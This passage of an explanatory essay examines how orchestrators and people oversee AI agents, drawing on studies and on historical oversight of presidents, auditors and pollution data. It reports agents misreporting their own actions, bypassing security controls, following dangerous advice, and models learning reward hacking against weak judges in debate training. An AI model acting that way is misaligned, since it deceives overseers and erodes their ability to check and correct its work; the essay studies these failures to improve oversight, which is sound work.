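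After one subagent contradicted another's dangerous advice, orchestrators still adopted the advice, or let the subagent that gave it do the work, in 72.0% of cases on average across 16 combinations of model and software. In OpenCode, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Kimi K2.6. This failure occurred in only 760 of the study's 27,826 valid runs, so the rates for single systems may be based on few cases.

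In many runs, no contradiction reached the orchestrator. When it could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response, compared with 48.8% when it had to consult all four. The software that carries messages between the agents also greatly affected what the orchestrator saw. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode but only 20.0% under OpenClaw, even when the software had started every subagent the orchestrator requested.

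Mao and colleagues hid the labels from one orchestrator, Minimax M3, which improved 20 of 24 measurements. But the score for actual harm got slightly worse under two of the three programs. Certifying the labels as genuine made that score worse under all three, though only barely under OpenClaw. A certificate can prove which model a subagent runs on, but that model may still have a poisoned document in its context.

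### Waiting for the outcome

In the contract example, the supplier's invoice will eventually show whether the price was fixed, but by then the company will have renewed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a similar delay at the consultancy Deloitte. Its A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. In Mao and colleagues' tasks, once a dangerous action was complete, the team undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases.

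A good outcome doesn't prove that the overseer judged well. Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 had the lowest harm scores of the eight orchestrators under OpenCode, but they were the most likely to keep following dangerous advice after a contradiction.

An overseer who sees a bad outcome may not be able to tell what caused it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task. Many different faults in a program can produce the same wrong output, so the people couldn't tell the agent which one to fix.

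Some errors have no visible outcome. If a subagent fails to mention a cheaper supplier, the company doesn't see what that supplier would have charged.

### People overseeing agents

People have the same cues as an orchestrator, and they can also use their own expertise to investigate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how well 36 participants did this as they completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it, so getting them to check more would not have been enough.

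An overseer who sees more of what the agent did can still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people felt overwhelmed and missed errors when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a redesigned display improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

People benefit from an AI system's answers when those answers are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper treats this difference as a sign of over-reliance, but seeing the answers did not make people less accurate even when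 the model was wrong.

Professionals also take shortcuts when they oversee agents at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents work, partly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. When they reviewed the results, many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One said that because an agent had written the code, "my understanding of it is very surface level." But the developers checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. Another developer read and approved every line of serious software, while several let agents work freely on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed.

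Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite these interviews and the three user studies to support a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements. It builds on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents, arguing that users approve so many requests that they stop reading them, and that they lose the skills they would need to judge the work. If developers then treat those approvals as a sign of success in training, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without thinking.

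The evidence is much stronger for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones. The user studies and interviews show people missing errors and understanding agents' work poorly. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on evidence from other settings, including an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. Neither study measured how well someone oversees an agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility and call for research on whether overseers' abilities decline in real use.

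They address the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. To help settle the question, an organisation could follow one of their proposals and plant known errors in agents' output, then record how many its reviewers catch. If the same reviewers caught fewer over time, that would be direct evidence that their reviewing was getting worse. If Saunders is right that a president needs experience to monitor advisers, such a decline would matter even if the agents' reports stayed as good.

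In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 6,623 user reports of an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't wanted. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In another 10.3%, the agent had misreported its own actions, for example by saying that it had updated a file when it hadn't.

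These figures don't show how often agents fail, because people post about what annoys or surprises them and can't post about a false report they never detected. The team also asked 73 experienced users whether they had encountered each type of failure, and their answers were unrelated to how often Reddit users mentioned it. Users' recall was also poor. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure when the survey opened by asking for an example.

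Users in the survey generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across 23 types of failure, the correlation between rated severity and rated ease of noticing was −0.61. Users rated agents bypassing security controls or misreporting their actions, for example, as both serious and hard to spot. These ratings are opinions from only 14 to 17 people per type of failure, and nobody tested whether those people could spot the failures.

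Users who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did users who only thought it plausible. People may learn from experience, which would support the objection to Mitchell and colleagues, or they may remember only the failures that were easy to notice. One participant who had experienced a failure now checks the actual changes to the code "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

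### Why more suspicion is no cure

An overseer who accepts too many wrong reports can catch more of them by being more suspicious, but will also reject more sound ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and that a relaxed overseer rejects 80% of the wrong reports and 20% of the sound ones, while a suspicious overseer rejects 95% of the wrong reports and 50% of the sound ones. The suspicious overseer then catches seven or eight more wrong reports but also rejects 285 more sound ones.

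These two overseers are almost equally good at telling wrong reports from sound ones. Psychologists measure that ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which is z(H) − z(F). Here H is the share of wrong reports that the overseer rejects, F is the share of sound reports it rejects, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. An overseer who rejects both kinds equally often has a d′ of zero. The relaxed overseer has a d′ of 1.68 and the suspicious one 1.64, so they differ mainly in how readily they reject reports.

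In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test seven models whose answers a simulated user challenged, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Two GPT-6 models told right challenges from wrong ones fairly well, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, while the Ministral and DeepSeek models stayed below 0.9. When the user cited a textbook that the model could not consult, five of the seven gave way more readily and four got worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

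Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived re-examination or rested on something they could check. With this instruction, wrong users who claimed to be experts persuaded Llama 3.3 70B 11% of the time instead of 97%, but right users who made the same claim also persuaded it less often, 38% of the time instead of 99%. If users were right nine times in ten, the instruction would cut the share of challenges that Llama handled correctly from 89% to 43%. If they were wrong nine times in ten, it would raise that share from 13% to 84%. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on how often the claims are wrong, which an overseer with little context rarely knows.

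Checking for specific errors can work better than general suspicion. Pradhan and Goley found that telling models to think critically about their sources had almost no effect. They also tried a checklist that named the statistical errors to look for. The table shows how far each model followed the dissenting source without and with the checklist, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
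|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |

Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics noticeably less also trusted the valid ones less. That description seems too harsh, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models. With GPT-5.4, the checklist reduced trust in the valid statistics very little. But an overseer can write such a checklist only if it already knows what kind of error to expect.

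Distrust can also stop a team from acting. In Chen's game, Gemini 2.5 Flash never learned to trust its teammates and kept checking them almost six times a game, even when the scripted agent was always right. It had the lowest score under every pattern of failures, and 99% of its eliminations came from rounds in which nobody had submitted a password. The game penalizes hesitation, so the result applies best to work where delay does harm, and less to decisions that can wait, such as whether to delete a database.

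Anthropic argues that no single level of trust would fix both failures it found. The listener in the scout experiment needed to doubt one source, but the groups whose agents each held one piece of the evidence needed to believe a lone dissenter. Making every agent more sceptical would help in the scout experiment and hurt the groups. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that it was better at judging which source to believe rather than more or less suspicious overall.

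## Does a second, independent source help?

Mythos 5 could identify the lying scout because the scouts' reports overlapped. Long before AI developers began giving the same task to two subagents, several American presidents arranged for their own sources to overlap in a similar way, though this took some time and caused some irritation.

### Roosevelt's overlapping assignments

Franklin Roosevelt often gave two officials overlapping jobs and left the boundary between them unclear. In the 1930s, Harold Ickes and Harry Hopkins ran separate public works agencies that competed for money and projects. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. argued in *The Coming of the New Deal* (1958) that Roosevelt did this on purpose. The rivals had to bring their quarrels to him, and each had good reason to tell him what the other had left out. He also kept informants outside the official hierarchy, including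 his wife, Eleanor, who toured the country and reported back to him.

Richard Neustadt's *Presidential Power* (1960) quotes an aide on what this was like. Roosevelt would ask him to look into some complicated business, and when he came back a couple of days later, the president already knew what the aide had found, along with something he had missed. Roosevelt usually didn't say who had told him. After this happened once or twice, the aide said, "you got damn careful about your information." The other sources added to what Roosevelt knew and also improved the aide's own reports, because the aide couldn't tell which of his claims the president could check.

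This evidence comes mostly from people who worked for Roosevelt or admired him, and it can't show how much he would otherwise have missed. Knowing more also didn't guarantee a better decision. In 1941 a newspaper columnist, John Franklin Carter, ran a small private intelligence unit for Roosevelt. That autumn one of Carter's investigators, Curtis Munson, reported that Japanese Americans on the West Coast were overwhelmingly loyal. Roosevelt received the report, but the following February he signed the order under which the army removed about 120,000 people from their homes.

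The method also caused constant feuds. Ickes offered to resign several times, and Roosevelt had to spend time soothing people he had set against each other.

### An orderly contest

The political scientist Alexander George wanted the benefits of rivalry with less disorder. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that advisers argue for competing policies in front of the president while a neutral manager, the "custodian", keeps the debate fair. The custodian finds an advocate for each serious option, helps advocates who lack staff or standing, and watches for signs that the process is failing. The national security adviser would normally do this job, and would stay out of the argument.

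George set three conditions. No side can have a large advantage in information, expertise, access to the president or skill at arguing. The president, or someone close to him, has to take part and watch over the process. And there must be enough time for a real exchange of views, which is hard to find in a crisis.

He also listed ways advice to presidents goes wrong. A president may depend on a single channel of information, or an unpopular option may have no advocate. Advisers may also settle their differences privately and bring him a unanimous recommendation, as Tuck's colleagues in the Reagan White House tried to do. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* describes the same habit in the Defense Department.

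Even a vigorous debate can show a leader only that his advisers disagree; it can't supply facts that none of them has. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers disagreed sharply about whether to intervene in Indochina to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and he decided against it. George considered this an unusually effective case of multiple advocacy, but conceded that none of the participants had an adequate analysis to support what they said. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, was preparing a detailed study, but it seems to have arrived after the decision.

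I. M. Destler raised a different problem in his published reply, *Comment* (1972). George had carefully defined the manager's role but hardly explained how the manager would get the power to perform it. A powerful cabinet secretary has little reason to face his opponents just because a neutral official asks him to. In Destler's view, Robert Cutler, the Eisenhower aide George offered as a model, had far less influence than the role would need. Destler also cited Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. Even after a fair hearing, the president will tend to favour the official who has to carry out the decision, and will be slow to overrule a secretary whose pride is at stake.

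A manager with enough power to force a debate can also slant it, and may become another intermediary who filters what the president hears.

In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens (1988) studied four decisions from the first two years of Carter's presidency, including the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. Decision-making in that period came close to George's model. The arrangement decayed when the national security adviser, who managed the debate, stopped protecting the free flow of information and open participation. It also failed to produce a range of options when the advisers already thought alike. Moens concluded that in that situation the manager should join the argument, despite George's rule against it, and that presidents should appoint people who disagree in the first place.

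Thirty years after his original article, George revisited the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but were hard to evaluate because governments had applied them unevenly. George was partly judging his own proposal, but the benefit they reported is consistent with Jost's finding that states with integrated institutions were less likely to start a crisis and then fail in it.

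### What Kennedy changed

In April 1961 President Kennedy let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Most of the officials who had judged the plan's main assumptions were also promoting it. Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked to have his Cuba experts study the plan, but the secretary of state refused because he wanted to keep the plan secret.

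Kennedy had a second opinion from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who gave the plan a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's *Bay of Pigs* (1979), the general who led their review had meant about 30%, but the number never reached the president. A second source is little use if its doubts are lost before they reach the person deciding, as happened to the warnings in Hu's memory notes.

Afterwards Kennedy moved his national security adviser into the White House and set up the Situation Room, which received cables directly from the departments. He also brought his brother Robert and Sorensen into foreign policy discussions, although neither was a specialist. George argues that such generalists are valuable because they can ask naive questions, and cites the political scientist Victor Thompson, who thought that experts often tacitly agree not to challenge one another's expertise.

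During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would speak more freely. Separate groups wrote the cases for an air strike and a naval blockade, then criticised each other's papers. Early discussion had concentrated on air strikes, but within days Kennedy also had a worked-out case for a blockade. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the strike told him it probably wouldn't destroy all the missiles.

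Two of George's students compared the crises using a psychologist's principles for leading group discussions. They found that Kennedy had broken most of the principles in 1961 and followed them in 1962. But they compared only one notorious failure with one celebrated success, and Kennedy had gained eighteen months' experience in between. The method also needed time. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing the blockade because the government kept its discovery secret. The openness didn't last to the end, either. Kennedy and a handful of advisers decided to secretly promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and most of the larger group didn't know about it.

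### Appointed dissenters

A leader with less time can ask somebody to argue against the favoured plan. Lyndon Johnson's undersecretary of state, George Ball, sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam, but his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that Ball could feel he had spoken up and the others could feel they had heard the opposing case, while the escalation continued. By one account that Alexander George cites, Vice President Hubert Humphrey argued against bombing North Vietnam in February 1965, and the White House shut him out of its inner councils for some months.

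Experiments suggest that people respond differently to real and assigned dissenters, even when the arguments are similar. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a real dissenter with groups in which a member openly played the part. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth argues that real dissent makes the majority consider more alternatives even when the dissenter is wrong, and that organisations use devil's advocates in the hope of getting this effect without the conflict.

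Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) studied how dissent affects a group's search for information, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members began with different preferences were less inclined to look only for supporting information than groups that agreed and used a devil's advocate. This is probably because listeners can discount an objection they know the speaker doesn't believe, and the speaker has little reason to keep pressing it. George and Stern still found that devil's advocates helped somewhat against conformity, so appointing one may be better than having no dissenter.

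The State Department tried to give sincere dissenters a way around their superiors. In 1970 a departmental task force admitted that policy faced no organised challenge from opposing views, and in 1971 the department created its Dissent Channel. Employees could send objections to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, which had to reply. The rules forbade retaliation.

In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. Nixon and Kissinger kept their policy and removed Blood from his post. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the message and replied. The Afghan government fell about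 a month after the warning.

In both cases the channel got the warning to Washington, but it couldn't make anyone act on it. Blood's removal shows why a rule against retaliation may not reassure people. Because most messages stay confidential, outsiders can't tell how often one has changed a decision.

### Two reviewers who miss the same things

AI agents don't resign or hold grudges over a second opinion, so the main expense of getting one is tokens. Giving each task to two subagents doubles the subagents' reading and the number of reports the orchestrator has to take in. Whether this is worth it depends on how often the second subagent catches what the first one missed.

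Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of errors. If they miss the same errors, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. In general, the share of errors both miss is 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

The table also assumes that each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound reports, with the same correlation, and that the overseer rejects a report if either reviewer objects.

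| Reviewers | Errors that get through | Sound reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two, unrelated mistakes (φ = 0) | 1% | 19% |
| Two, partly shared mistakes (φ = 0.39) | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Two, identical mistakes (φ = 1) | 10% | 10% |

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, then converted the average correlation φ into a number of independent votes with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. Nine judges are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

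The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%). Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap in errors.

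Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both reviewers with more accurate models could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch by comparing the reviewers' answers.

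A majority vote can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An orchestrator that followed the majority of its subagents' reports would often have rejected a correct one.

Getting a second opinion from another company's AI doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones would. Judges from the same model family shared more errors than judges from different families on one test, but not on another.

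### Making copies less alike

Another problem is that copies of one model tend to do the same thing when their contexts are similar. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 independently created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". In another test, the company asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents working on similar projects also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since their contexts will differ.

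Two subagents with the same brief and contract are therefore likely to overlook the same clause on page 40. A developer can make the second one more useful by changing what it reads or what it looks for. For instance, it could study the supplier's past invoices or search the contract only for ways the price might rise.

One of Anthropic's experiments gives some support for this. A group of 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview chose where to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, while other agents worked separately on parts of the code that the researchers had selected. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, with 12 in common. The separate agents found nine flaws that the group missed, even though the group used about four times as many tokens. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search, which partly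 explains the small overlap.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) analyses a similar choice for political leaders. An adviser who shares the leader's aims may also have much the same information, while a more biased adviser may know something new. The leader has to weigh the extra information against the extra bias.

### Debate before a judge who hasn't read the text

Debate is meant to make a second agent more useful by giving it a reason to attack the first one's report. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. If one debater leaves out an inconvenient fact, the other can gain by mentioning it.

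*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a judge who knew less than the debaters, much as an orchestrator knows less than its subagents. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments, up to 900 words in all, with marks showing which quotations came from the story. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

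| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story itself got 92.5%, so debate closed much but not all of the gap. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. An overseer with only one source may therefore do worse as that source becomes more persuasive.

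Later the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, and it beat a single adviser on all of them. Debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone when the judge couldn't see a source article, but the benefit was small or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate never did as well as giving the judge the article. They also warned that the single adviser was a weak comparison, because the experiment made it argue for the wrong answer half the time.

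In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, agree or disagree with it. The judge could see the whole problem. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself.

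In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. With the gpt-oss models, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. On the coding problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second adviser that defended its own solution, but this still did worse than debate. One critique gave nearly all of debate's benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

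People may gain more from debate than AI judges do, though the studies conflict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about a scientific or technical topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50%. The questions had two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Among AI judges with no assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

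*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that debate made people more accurate. But in that study, AI judges given human personas were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. Human panels did best when members voted separately after the debate and confident votes counted more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, but it did not help panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

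Copies can still make useful critics if training rewards them for finding faults. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers themselves. However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing longer and longer critiques, whether or not the solution was right.

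In Khan's debates, the researchers supplied two answers, one of which was always correct. Many real tasks lack this advantage, such as a request to find out whether anything is wrong with a company. A critic can agree or disagree with a report without a pair of answers, but to notice a clause missing from the report, it has to read the contract too. If both agents read the same contract and take the clause for routine wording, they have nothing to debate.

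## Does direct access to the evidence help?

An overseer who doubts a report on a contract could read the contract herself or send someone else to read it. Armies and governments have long used checks like these, and economists have measured the effects of two of them on a large scale.

### Sending someone to look

The military historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), used the phrase "directed telescope" for a trusted observer whom a commander sends to observe one part of his army. In *The Directed Telescope*, a study for the US Army, Griffin (1985) traces the practice back to Alexander the Great and gives most credit to Napoleon. Napoleon relied on routine reports from his subordinates, but he often found that the reports lacked detail. They also tended to omit morale and leadership or describe them with bias.

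He therefore kept a small group of officers who could go around the chain of command. He told one of them, Lebrun, to visit a corps and report on its commander, infantry, artillery, supply trains, stores and hospitals, along with any rumours in the camp. A standard form would not have covered rumours. The corps commander also had no say in what Lebrun looked at, so he couldn't hide something by leaving it out of his own report.

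But Napoleon still hadn't seen the hospitals himself and was relying on Lebrun's report. The observer is another intermediary, so the method works only as well as his judgement. Griffin writes that Napoleon needed these officers to tell vital information from the rest and to understand his intentions, among other qualities. But an observer who thinks like the commander may overlook the same things. Griffin studied famous commanders, chose his cases partly by what his college's library held, and did not compare them with commanders who managed without such officers. His study explains how the method works but is weak evidence of how much it helped.

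An inspector general is a permanent observer with a legal right to see the records. Congress set up the modern American system in 1978, with inspectors general in twelve departments and agencies. Each works inside the agency but also reports to Congress, and the agency's head usually can't stop an audit. After Iran-Contra, Congress gave the CIA an inspector general whom only the president could remove.

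A legal right to see the evidence can still fail in practice. In 2015 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the department could withhold some wiretap, grand jury and credit records from its own inspector general, and Congress had to pass another law to restore his access. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued.

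Inspectors general publish large estimates of the money their own work could save. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken's study of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, is better evidence that audits change behaviour. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads and worked out what the materials should have cost. In villages where officials knew that a government audit was certain, instead of facing the usual 4% chance, the share of spending that the engineers couldn't account for was about eight percentage points lower, though much of the money still went missing.

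### Changing what auditors gain from a false report

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator depends on the report, but the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers, working with the regulator, randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed this arrangement for them for two years.

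They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy, paying the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

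The colleges also rechecked some factories under the old arrangement, where the auditors didn't expect it. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

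The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements in the same season reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The regulator punished those factories most severely, so they had the most to lose from an accurate report. A few extreme readings at the other factories explain part of this reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

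The experiment can't show how much the rechecks contributed, because all the changes except the accuracy pay began together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy pay started, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but nobody had randomised its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. If factories had kept the right to choose their auditors, for example, auditors with a reputation for leniency would have won business despite the rechecks.

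The regulator could have become suspicious without visiting a factory. Factories under the old arrangement reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't doing all the work they reported.

### Taking the officials out of the channel

China's central government had a similar problem with local officials, who collected air pollution readings and sent them to Beijing. Their promotion depended partly on meeting targets, which came to include cleaner air. From 2012 the government automated the system, so monitoring stations sent readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. The reported level of PM10, particles up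 to 10 micrometres across, rose at once and stayed higher.

In an earlier version of the study, first issued in 2019, Greenstone and colleagues put the increase at 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. The stations measured PM10 with the same equipment and method as before. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump when the stations were automated, so the air had probably not become dirtier. But local officials could no longer leave out bad hours or write down a lower number, and computers at the centre could compare neighbouring stations and flag readings that didn't fit.

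The jump varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 had clearly under-reported, with larger gaps in poorer and more polluted places. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives an average increase of 28.2 micrograms across the cities. Fraud may not explain all of this increase, because the new rules required 20 hours of readings for a daily average instead of 12, and stations may previously have missed some hours for innocent reasons.

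In Gujarat, auditors still wrote the reports but had less to gain from false ones. Chinese officials had as much reason as before to understate pollution, but they could no longer edit the readings. Automated reporting works well when an instrument can measure what the overseer wants to know, but no instrument measures whether a contract clause matters. Automation also doesn't stop people from interfering with the instrument, and Chinese media have described people spraying water in front of monitors.

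An AI subagent's work produces many facts that need no judgement, such as which pages it opened, which it couldn't open, and whether a program passed its tests. The software that runs the subagent can record these facts and send them directly to the orchestrator. In the delegated searches that Stojanovska and colleagues tested, telling subagents to list the pages they couldn't open helped little and inconsistently. A developer could instead have the software add that list to every report.

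### Reports that cite their sources

When a claim does need judgement, a subagent can at least point to the evidence for it. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a research system in which subagents must attach a source to every important conclusion. The source must state or directly imply the claim, not just cover the same topic. A subagent that saw only a search engine's preview of a page must say so in the citation. The orchestrator is told that subagents can misread sources and that it must verify anything that would change the direction of the research.

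The orchestrator does seem to check its subagents' work. On one test of general research tasks, 26.4% of its actions were opening pages and only 11.1% were new searches. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator following the subagents' citations. In one of their examples, three subagents gave the same Australian motorway as the answer to a puzzle. The orchestrator noticed that one clue about the builders didn't quite fit, and sent two more subagents to check before it answered.

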